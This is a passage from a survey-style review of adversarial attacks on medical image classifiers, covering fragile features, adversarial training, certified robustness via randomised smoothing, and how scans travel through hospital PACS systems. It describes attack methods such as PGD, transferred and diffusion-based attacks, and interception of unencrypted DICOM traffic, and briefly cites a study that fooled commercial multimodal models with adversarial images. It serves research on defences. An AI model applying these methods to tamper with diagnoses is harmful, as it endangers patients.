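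Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interpreted the experiment as a form of distillation, in which the second network learns to copy the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying to their critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, pointed out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They accepted that the second network copies the first one's features, but argued that copying them could not make it accurate unless they were useful.

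Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. The attack had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, but its images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images, with labels assigned by a fixed rule, classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images.

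Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed at changes of 0.01. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Medical labels also contain errors, especially for borderline images, so such overfitting could make medical networks more fragile, but this is a conjecture.

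Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. Some arise from useful features and others do not, and a defence has to deal with both kinds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

It is less clear what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with features people can see, rather than being separate quirks of the dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns are of little use outside ordinary training with labels, and they see them as shortcuts for that one way of training. On small photographs in 200 classes, a network that learned from the fragile patterns alone kept about 65% of normal accuracy when it trained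 with labels, but a diffusion model kept only 14%. Most medical classifiers in this field train with labels, however, so they could still use the shortcuts.

Li's team also cast doubt on a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a training set containing only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set seemed to produce a robust network, but Li's team found that its robustness to AutoAttack was limited. The original argument for fragile patterns is based on photographs, and researchers did not publish experiments on biomedical images until 2026.

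### Are medical networks especially fragile?

Ma and colleagues claimed, partly on the basis of an uneven comparison, that medical image models are more vulnerable to attack than models trained on photographs. Dong and colleagues repeated the claim in their survey. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026), a paper on malaria microscopy, also repeats it and adds further explanations, including standardised images, similar foregrounds and backgrounds, and a shortage of labels.

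Ma's team considered the use of very large networks for simple tasks the most important cause. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs. They took this as a sign of oversized networks, but did not compare networks of different sizes.

Rodriguez and colleagues trained five networks, each at least 95% accurate on clean images. These are the networks' accuracies under PGD, at the attack budgets where they differed most.

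| Network | Chest X-ray, budget 1 | Skin, budget 0.1 | OCT, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The five-layer network did far better than the rest, but it also has a different design, so its size may not be the only reason. Size made little difference between ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 on skin images and OCT scans. The team used only FGSM and PGD, and on X-rays PGD lowered the five-layer network's accuracy by just half a point more than FGSM did. The loss may be almost linear around each image, which would make FGSM close to the best attack, or PGD may not have been working properly. AutoAttack, adapted to the number of classes, could help show which explanation is right.

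After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four ResNets on X-rays and skin images but the least robust on OCT, with 47.3% against 68.0% for ResNet-50. On handwritten digits, *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that larger networks are usually more robust, up to a point. Network size therefore seems to matter for some medical tasks, but it has been only partly tested as a cause and is not a general rule.

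The evidence that fine texture is a cause is weaker. Ma's team highlighted the most influential pixels and found that these covered a larger area in some medical images than in photographs. They suggested that biological texture draws the network's attention to irrelevant regions, but admitted that photographs can have complex textures too. They did not test this directly by changing the texture and keeping everything else the same. In Yao's stress test, medical features moved further than those of photographs, but this measures fragility and does not show that texture causes it.

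Pretraining on photographs may make medical networks more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a substitute model. Many of these networks start from parameters learned on ImageNet, so an attacker's substitute may resemble the target more than it otherwise would. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) compared pretrained networks with randomly initialised ones. On retinal images, transferred attacks cut the target's diagnostic AUC from 0.94 to 0.00 when both target and substitute were pretrained, and from 0.86 to 0.44 when both were randomly initialised. The effect was smaller on chest X-rays and reversed on tissue slides, where pretraining had not improved accuracy.

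These results concern attacks transferred from another model, so they don't show that pretraining makes a network easier to fool when the attacker has its parameters. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that an attacker can use photographs to compute one perturbation that fools a medical network on many images. The attacker therefore doesn't need medical data, which are often hard to get.

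Small datasets are a plausible reason why defences fail, but the evidence is mixed. Tramèr cites theoretical work proving that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification on some artificial tasks. The same requirement then applies to detectors. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) reports that adversarial training on large collections of X-rays caused no significant loss of diagnostic AUC, but the method also normalised clean and attacked images separately, which the researchers considered necessary.

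Bortsova's team, however, found that transferred attacks had hardly any effect on networks trained from random initial weights on small datasets, including about 4,000 retinal images or X-rays. The team's substitute models had trained on different and larger datasets, which makes transfer harder, so a white-box attack might have given a different result. More training data alone does not prevent transferred attacks. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) fooled commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by using plain PGD on public image networks, and they called visual robustness "still largely unsolved".

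Some of the same experiments count against the idea that medical images are fragile as a group. In Rodriguez's tests, ResNet-50 fell to about 44% on skin images at a budget of 0.1, but fell to 36% on OCT scans only at a budget of 2. This twentyfold difference between two medical tasks is larger than the roughly eightfold difference Ma's team reported between medical images and photographs. The five-layer network's results also suggest that the same X-rays can be easy or hard to attack, depending on the network.

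After adversarial training, the best result on chest X-rays was 82% at a budget of 10, while the best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites had about 79% at 4/255. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the attacks differed, so these results don't show that X-rays are easier to protect. A fair comparison would use the same architecture, image size, number of classes and attack for both kinds of image, and neither Ma's team nor Rodriguez's ran one.

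## Robustness that holds under strong attacks, and robustness that is proved

Adversarial training has held up best of the defences discussed so far. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the two adversarially trained defences they examined, and adversarial training showed substantial robustness under AutoAttack in a 2026 test on medical images. But a better attack might still succeed where these failed, so some researchers have turned to defences whose robustness they can prove.

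### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training. With PGD as the attack, the algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the perturbation budget and run PGD against the current network, often for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters.
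4. Adjust the parameters to lower this loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although PGD would have found a different one for a slightly different network. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem from optimisation, which implies that if step 2 has found the worst permitted perturbation, the gradient computed there is also the right one for lowering the worst-case loss. If the attack in step 2 is too weak to find that perturbation, the network learns to resist images that are not the worst case.

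An adversarially trained network is an ordinary network with no extra components for an attacker to get round, so a strong standard attack is already close to an adaptive one. During training, each version of the network also faces attacks that use all its parameters. Most other defences face such attacks only after publication, if at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called adversarial training the most successful empirical defence to date.

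The attacked images used for training must be generated afresh as the network changes. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) first retrained a network several times, each time on images that had fooled its previous version, and gained no robustness. Robustness improved when they generated the images during training. The lung-nodule ensemble that Levy's team attacked probably failed for a similar reason, since its designers seem to have trained it on a fixed set of attacked images.

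### AutoAttack on five kinds of medical image

The best evidence for medical images comes from Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They trained a WRN-16-8 convolutional network on each of five collections from MedMNIST, a public set of small medical images. They tuned the training settings for each collection and stopped adversarial training when robustness on separate validation images was best. They used ten-step PGD for adversarial training and AutoAttack for the final test, both with a budget of 4/255.

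The team reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that common diagnoses don't dominate. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks did far better than those with standard training, which fell to 0% except that one of them still classified a single breast image correctly.

| Images | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 76.1% | 57.5% | 11% |
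| Chest X-ray (PneumoniaMNIST) | 83.7% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Retinal OCT (OctMNIST) | 72.6% | 59.0% | 25% |
| Abdominal CT (OrganSMNIST) | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 74.8% | 64.8% | 50% |

The last column matters because a network that always predicts "pneumonia" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and no attack can lower it. The 64.8% for breast ultrasound is therefore only about 15 points better than a network that gives every image the same label. The 57.5% for colon tissue is much more impressive because that task has nine classes.

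The results for the two-class tasks are also less certain. AutoAttack's standard set needs at least four classes, and Mouton and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it to chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. If they left out some of the attacks, the true robust accuracy could be lower than reported.

Another limit is that the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. An attack with the same budget could do much more damage at clinical resolution, where small changes add up over many more pixels. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends in larger images but did not test this.

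### The price in accuracy

Adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. On colon tissue, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, and on OCT scans from 82.9% to 72.6%. Training also took about ten times as much computation, because PGD computes ten gradients before each update.

The loss function helps explain the lower accuracy. Mouton's team used a version of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

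$$L = -\log f(x)_y + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f(x) contains the network's probabilities for each class, and f(x)_y is the probability of the correct class. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change when the attacker adds δ. The constant β, which was 5 in this study, sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

Suppose a network gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% on a clean X-ray and 60% after an attack. The first term is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.11 + 5 × 0.23, or about 1.24. A second network gives 70% on the clean X-ray and 60% after the attack. Its first term is higher, at 0.36, but its KL divergence is only 0.02, so its total loss is about 0.47. Training therefore favours the second network, although it gives the correct diagnosis a lower probability on the clean X-ray.

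Some of the patterns that the network stops using are informative. Mouton and colleagues used medical images to repeat the experiment by Ilyas's team. They trained networks on slightly altered images whose new labels matched the alteration instead of the visible content. These networks reached 59.2% accuracy on unaltered images of colon tissue and 81.6% on unaltered chest X-rays. However, the team chose the new labels at random, and Goh had found that some visible information leaks into this version of the experiment. Fragile patterns may therefore not account for all of the accuracy.

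Robust training can help when image quality changes. Mouton's team also tested the networks on MedMNIST-C, which applies blur, noise, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions to the same images.

| Images | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal OCT | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

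On these figures, the robust network has the higher average accuracy only if more than about 37% of tissue images or 24% of OCT scans are corrupted in this way, which is far more than most hospitals would hope to see. The comparison also favours the robust network, because the team did not train the standard one on blurred or noisy copies, which takes less computation than adversarial training. Unlike with the other image types, adversarial training did not give the best results on corrupted chest X-rays.

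Artificial corruption only approximates the change to a new scanner or hospital. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, studied a real change of source by training networks on tissue slides from a public cancer archive and testing them on patients from hospitals in Aachen and Bern. Adversarial training lowered the diagnostic AUC on unaltered slides from 0.960 to 0.954 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 for stomach cancer. These drops were small, as one would expect from the tiny training budget, but the team did not find the large gains that Mouton's team found on corrupted images. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report better performance under distribution shift on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound, but they combined adversarial training with data augmentation.

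Balli and colleagues found no significant loss of performance. Their network was a model observer, which predicts how clearly a person would see a faint object in a CT image and where the object is. Physicists can use such predictions to find the lowest radiation dose that still produces usable scans. The images showed a plastic test object with cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide, a much simpler subject than a patient. The result shows that the loss can be close to zero on some tasks, but it is a poor guide to the loss in diagnosis.

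### Weaker tests on CT scans and tissue slides

The robustness results for the model observer are less convincing than those for MedMNIST, because Balli and colleagues used only two attacks, FGSM and CW. Before adversarial training, CW changed the network's visibility rating in 52% of images. After training, CW succeeded in 7% of images, or 13% when the training also covered the object's position. FGSM still succeeded about 60% of the time after training, at a budget of 0.1.

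CW searches for a small change but has no fixed limit on its size, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time. Its 52% success rate suggests that something hindered it, especially as one-step FGSM reached 75%. The network produces a single score between 0 and 1, which the team converted into four classes for the attack, and this conversion may have given CW a poor gradient. Part of the fall from 52% to 7% could then be due to the attack getting stuck. A PGD attack directly on the score would be a better test.

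Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, to compare ResNet with a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The table gives diagnostic AUCs under PGD.

| Network and task | Clean | Budget 0.00025 | Budget 0.00075 | Budget 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, kidney | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
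| ResNet, kidney, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT, kidney | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ViT, kidney, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| ResNet, stomach | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| ResNet, stomach, adversarially trained | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |

These budgets are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest is about 0.4 of a grey level, so saving the slide as an ordinary 8-bit image would round the change away. Adversarial training clearly helped at this scale, but the table does not show whether it would help at one or four grey levels.

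The team concluded that vision transformers are inherently robust and recommended them for pathology, but the evidence is doubtful. At a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, PGD fooled the undefended ResNet on only 64% of kidney image tiles and AutoAttack on only 55%. A working attack should succeed almost every time at that budget, and Finlayson's team had reduced medical ResNets to 0% accuracy with a fifth of it. AutoAttack should also do at least as well as plain PGD. The attacks probably needed better settings, which might shrink the transformer's lead. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that most of today's large pathology models are built on vision transformers, and that attacks designed for the way these networks combine patches have been effective.

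### Attacks outside the pixel budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change, up to a maximum size. The retinal network by Li, Pan and Zhu lost most of its accuracy under PGD when that maximum doubled. A different kind of change can be even harder to resist.

One of the six attacks on tissue slides, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a small amount to each pixel. At its three settings, AdvDrop fooled the standard ResNet on 69%, 68% and 56% of tiles. It fooled the adversarially trained ResNet on 69%, 76% and 76%, so the training gave no protection and may have made the network more vulnerable. Adversarial training did help a larger convolutional network, reducing AdvDrop's success rate at the last setting from 70% to 52%. Resistance to small pixel changes therefore carries over to AdvDrop in some cases, but not reliably.

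Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, set no limit on how much their attack could change each pixel. A diffusion model redraws the X-ray using a text prompt that describes a chest X-ray but contains one made-up word. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and the diffusion model adds noise to a compressed version of the X-ray and removes it again, guided by these numbers. The attacker adjusts only the text encoder until the classifier misdiagnoses the redrawn X-ray, and keeps the successful image closest to the original.

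Pal's team tried several defences on a network that looks for many chest diseases at once. Its diagnostic AUC on clean X-rays was 0.799.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | CW | Text-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Retraining, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
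| Retraining, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

Blurring and compression barely helped, which makes sense because both are designed to remove fine noise, while the diffusion model changes broader structures and textures. Retraining helped a little more, but the best AUC was only slightly above random guessing.

Pal and colleagues call the retraining "adversarial training", but they used attacked images generated beforehand, which is close to the method that gave Balli's team no robustness. The table therefore doesn't show how a network would do if it were trained against new attacks generated during training. Such a network might well fail too, because redrawing an X-ray can change many pixels by more than four grey levels, and training with a budget of 4/255 gives no reason to expect resistance to changes that large.

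The claim that this attack is stronger than PGD is also unproven. On one network, PGD lowered the AUC for detecting a partly deflated lung from 0.756 to only 0.745, while one-step FGSM lowered it to 0.733. A well-configured PGD attack should lower the AUC far more than either of these did.

When an attack has no pixel budget, someone has to check that the disease still looks the same in the altered image. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn X-rays in the test for a partly deflated lung, but for only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. In the remaining quarter of that second test, the diffusion model may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

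### From random noise to a guarantee

Some researchers doubt that medicine needs worst-case robustness. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, propose measuring how often a random change within some limit leaves the diagnosis correct. By this measure, a ResNet-18 with 90.7% accuracy on clean images of colon tissue scored 66.0% under random defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. These scores are useful to a hospital with an ageing microscope, but they are little help in judging robustness against an attacker, who can search for a rare change that causes a wrong diagnosis.

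Randomised smoothing connects the two views, because it converts a probability under random noise into a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. Take any classifier f. To diagnose an image x, add random noise to many copies of it, run f on each copy and return the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η changes each pixel independently, with a standard deviation of σ. The new classifier g is the one that gets the guarantee.

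The guarantee holds only if the L2 size of the attacker's change δ is below a limit. This size, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues found the exact limit. The argument for two diagnoses is as follows.

Suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies of an X-ray as pneumonia, with p above one half. The attacker adds δ to the X-ray, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The guarantee has to hold for every classifier with this value of p, including the one that is best for the attacker. That classifier assigns "pneumonia" to a region that contains a share p of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one. Points further along the direction of δ become relatively more likely after the shift, so this region is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

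Only the position along δ now matters, and in that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original X-ray to have a share p of the cloud behind it. After the shift, the share behind it is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

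"Pneumonia" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means that the expression in brackets is positive. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. An attack of size 0.25 can lower the share of "pneumonia" answers from 99% to no less than 91%, and an attack of size 0.5 to no less than 63%. With more than two diagnoses, if p_A is the share of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, the radius becomes

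$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The proof does not depend on how f works or what the attacker knows, so even an adaptive attack within the radius cannot change g's answer. The formula gives the largest radius that can be proved from these probabilities alone. To narrow the gap between proved and measured robustness, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a different radius by also using how quickly the network's output can change.

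Nobody can compute p exactly in practice, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, typically 0.1%. The sample size also limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the lower bound on p is 0.9993, and the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.80.

### How large is a radius of 0.58?

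The L2 size of a faint change to the whole image grows with the number of pixels. On a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 1/255 everywhere measures

$$\sqrt{224 \times 224}\,\times\frac{1}{255} = \frac{224}{255} = 0.88$$

A radius of 0.58 is too small to cover it, and so is 0.80, the largest radius available from 10,000 copies at this noise level. These are the sizes of some other changes that affect every value in an image.

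| Image | Change to every value | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, greyscale | 1/255 | 0.13 |
| 224 × 224, greyscale | 1/255 | 0.88 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 1/255 | 1.52 |
| 512 × 512, greyscale | 1/255 | 2.01 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 4/255 | 6.09 |

A radius of 0.58 does cover larger changes to fewer pixels, such as 14 grey levels at 100 pixels or 46 grey levels at 10. This isn't always desirable in medicine, because the guarantee that the diagnosis stays the same also applies when the change is a real finding, such as a speck of calcium, which might cover only a few pixels on a shrunken mammogram.

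More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts pixels by about 64 grey levels but protects against changes of less than one level per pixel across the whole image. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen's team certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 2.0, they certified 19%, with 57% accuracy on clean images. They point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which helps more with large objects than with small ones.

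These limits support the argument in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. An attacker can use a change larger than the certified radius, or one like Pal's. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) aims to extend smoothing to changes in an image's content, which a limit on pixel changes describes poorly.

### Certified outlines of organs and lesions

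Laousy, Araujo and colleagues produced the first certified results for medical segmentation (*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, 2023). They built on SegCertify, a method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev that applies smoothing to each pixel's label. A pixel gets a certified label only if the probability of its most common label under noise exceeds a threshold τ (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). Otherwise the system leaves the pixel undecided.

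Laousy's team set τ to 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, every certified pixel has a radius of 0.67σ, which gives 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67 for the three noise levels they tried. They also had to allow for the number of pixels, because a 0.1% chance of error at each one could leave about 262 wrongly certified pixels in a 512 by 512 X-ray. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the simplest way to certify every pixel would take too many noisy copies. Laousy's team used 100 copies and a statistical correction for multiple tests that abstains on uncertain pixels.

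An ordinary segmentation network performs poorly on noisy images, so the team placed a diffusion model in front of it to remove the noise in a single step. Kassis's team had broken diffusion-based purifiers, but their attacks do not invalidate this guarantee, because the proof treats the denoiser as part of f and depends only on how often the whole system gives the same answer under noise.

These are the certified Dice scores, out of 100, for a network called ResUNet++.

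| Noise σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97 | 94 | 93 | Not listed |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 95 | 93 | 78 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 94 | 91 | 63 | 83 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 90 | 87 | 28 | 77 |

Lungs and hearts are large and keep good outlines even in heavy noise, but thin structures such as clavicles lose most of their certified outline. A small tumour would probably behave more like a clavicle than like a lung. SegCertify without the diffusion model did slightly better on clavicles at the lowest noise level, with a score of 83, but fell to 0 at the highest.

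The certified scores also depended on the choice of network. On one collection of chest X-rays, ResUNet++ kept a certified score of 90 for lungs at the highest noise level, while another common network, DeepLabv2, fell to 4. The scores may also be too high for all the networks. Laousy's team ignored the undecided class when calculating Dice. If this means that they left out undecided pixels altogether, the score omits many of the hardest pixels, which tend to lie along the edges.

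The certificates are sound, but their largest radius, 0.67, is a third of the size of a one-grey-level change to every pixel of a 512 by 512 X-ray. One grey level is the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit file can store in a pixel.

### Certified vision-language models

A medical vision-language model learns from images paired with text. It can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions of each diagnosis, called prompts. Retraining such a large model to cope with noise takes a lot of computation, so *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) adjusts only the prompts.

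They tried two methods, separately and together. The few-shot method adjusts the prompts in advance, using 16 labelled examples per class with added noise. The zero-shot method adjusts them again for every new image, by making the model's answers on 100 noisy copies of that image more confident and consistent. The table gives certified accuracy on colon tissue images in nine classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. The first column of results is for a diffusion denoiser with ordinary prompts.

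| Radius | Diffusion denoiser | Few-shot prompts | Both prompt methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.0% | 52.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.4% | 48.4% |
| 1.5 | 16.0% | 17.6% | 45.6% |

The proof does not seem to cover the last column, which looks by far the best. The smoothing theorem applies only when the same classifier is used on the original and the attacked image. Here the prompts depend on the image, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the prompts, and with them the classifier. A certificate for the original prompts therefore gives no guarantee about the new ones. Adjusting the prompts separately inside each noisy run would restore the guarantee, because the adjustment would then be part of f, but it would take far more computation.

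The few-shot prompts stay fixed, so their certificates are valid. The images were 224 by 224 pixels in colour, and changing every value in such an image by one grey level gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.52. At a radius just under that, the few-shot method certified 17.6% of images, compared with about 11% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Some certified accuracies are close to what guessing would achieve. A classifier that gives every image the same answer has an unlimited certified radius, and noise can push a network towards doing this. On chest X-rays with three classes, the combined method had a certified accuracy of 32.0% at a radius of 0.75 and an accuracy of 34.6% on clean images, while guessing would give 33%. The certificate may guarantee little more than a constant answer, so readers need to compare certified accuracy with guessing as well as with accuracy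 on clean images.

Smoothing has to count answers from a fixed set, and a model that writes free text doesn't have one. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues get around this by sorting the responses into categories, such as harmful and harmless. The same method could certify whether a generated radiology report mentions a collapsed lung, but not the rest of its wording.

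### Certifying confidence

A doctor may act on a network's confidence as well as its diagnosis. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence are right. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to limit how far an attack can disturb calibration. In reviewing earlier work on certification in medical imaging, they name only two papers, one on segmentation and one on prompts and diffusion models.

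They group images by confidence and, for each group, add three numbers:

$$|\text{accuracy}-\text{confidence}| \;\le\; \text{clean error} + \text{sampling error} + L \cdot R$$

L is an estimate of how quickly the confidence can change as the image changes, and R is the size of the attack, here 0.1 in L2 norm. For a group of 200 images with a calibration error of 0.05 on clean images, the sampling error is about 0.10. With L = 2, the last term is 0.20, and the limit is 0.35.

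This method needs no retraining or noisy copies, but its limit is not a true guarantee. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at the original image, but a function can be flat at that point and steep a short distance away. Gradient masking produces this flatness. A network that is almost certain of its answer may have a gradient close to zero, which makes L small even if an attacker can change the answer.

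In tests of vision transformers on eight MedMNIST collections, the limit held against ordinary attacks such as FGSM and PGD in 90% to 99% of confidence groups. It held far less often on three collections whose test images differed from the calibration images, falling to 23% of groups in some tests with a ResNet-18. None of these attacks targeted calibration or the limit itself. An adaptive attacker would look for images where the gradient is small but the confidence changes sharply nearby, and could probably break the limit more often.

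## Attack conditions and protection in hospital systems

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the image file and can pass an altered version to the model. In a hospital, the attacker first has to get access to the image between the scanner and the model, and learn something about the model. They also need a reason to prefer invisible noise to cruder tampering.

### The image's path through the hospital

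A technician controls a CT scanner from a workstation, which sends each finished scan to the central server of the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Radiologists retrieve scans from this server, and diagnostic software would normally do the same. The scans are sent using the DICOM standard. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM defines both a file format and a network protocol.

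*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the points where an attacker could alter a scan. An attacker who controls the central server, or its connection to the scanners, can reach every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only the scans that radiologist opens. The attacker has to alter the image after the scan and before the diagnosis, which may follow immediately, so they would probably need software that works without supervision.

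Hospitals have often left these systems open to outsiders. Mirsky's team used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, list several such surveys from 2015 to 2020 and note that the number of exposed systems grew.

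These counts overstate the opportunity for an adversarial attack, because most of them are counts of images that outsiders could view. Replacing an image before it is used for diagnosis is harder than viewing it, although a security researcher has shown that some web portals also let an intruder modify scans.

A test by Mirsky's team provides more direct evidence. With a hospital's permission, they intercepted and altered scans on the way from a working CT scanner to the PACS, using a medical dummy as the patient. The scans crossed the network in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. The team then asked around and learned that hospitals do not usually encrypt internal PACS traffic, partly because older equipment doesn't support it. The test covered only one hospital, but the weakness doesn't seem unusual.

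There appears to be no published report of an adversarial-noise attack on a clinical system. Finlayson's team knew of none in 2019. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, September 2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks of any kind against radiology departments specifically. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a wrong diagnosis caused by noise looks like any other mistake by the model unless someone compares the image with an untouched copy.

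### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who cannot buy the diagnostic product and extract its network has to train a substitute and hope that attacks built on it also work on the target. Bortsova's team measured how closely the substitute has to resemble the target, using 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. For each image type, they randomly split the training images in half and trained the target on one half. They trained substitutes on the same half, on the other half, or on a quarter of the training images taken from that other half, using either the target's architecture or a different one.

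The attacker could not submit images to the target. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 grey levels. Randomly shuffling the same perturbations across the pixels lowered the target's diagnostic AUC by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise rather than its amount.

These are the target's diagnostic AUCs, averaged over FGSM and PGD, for networks that started from random parameters.

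| Attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
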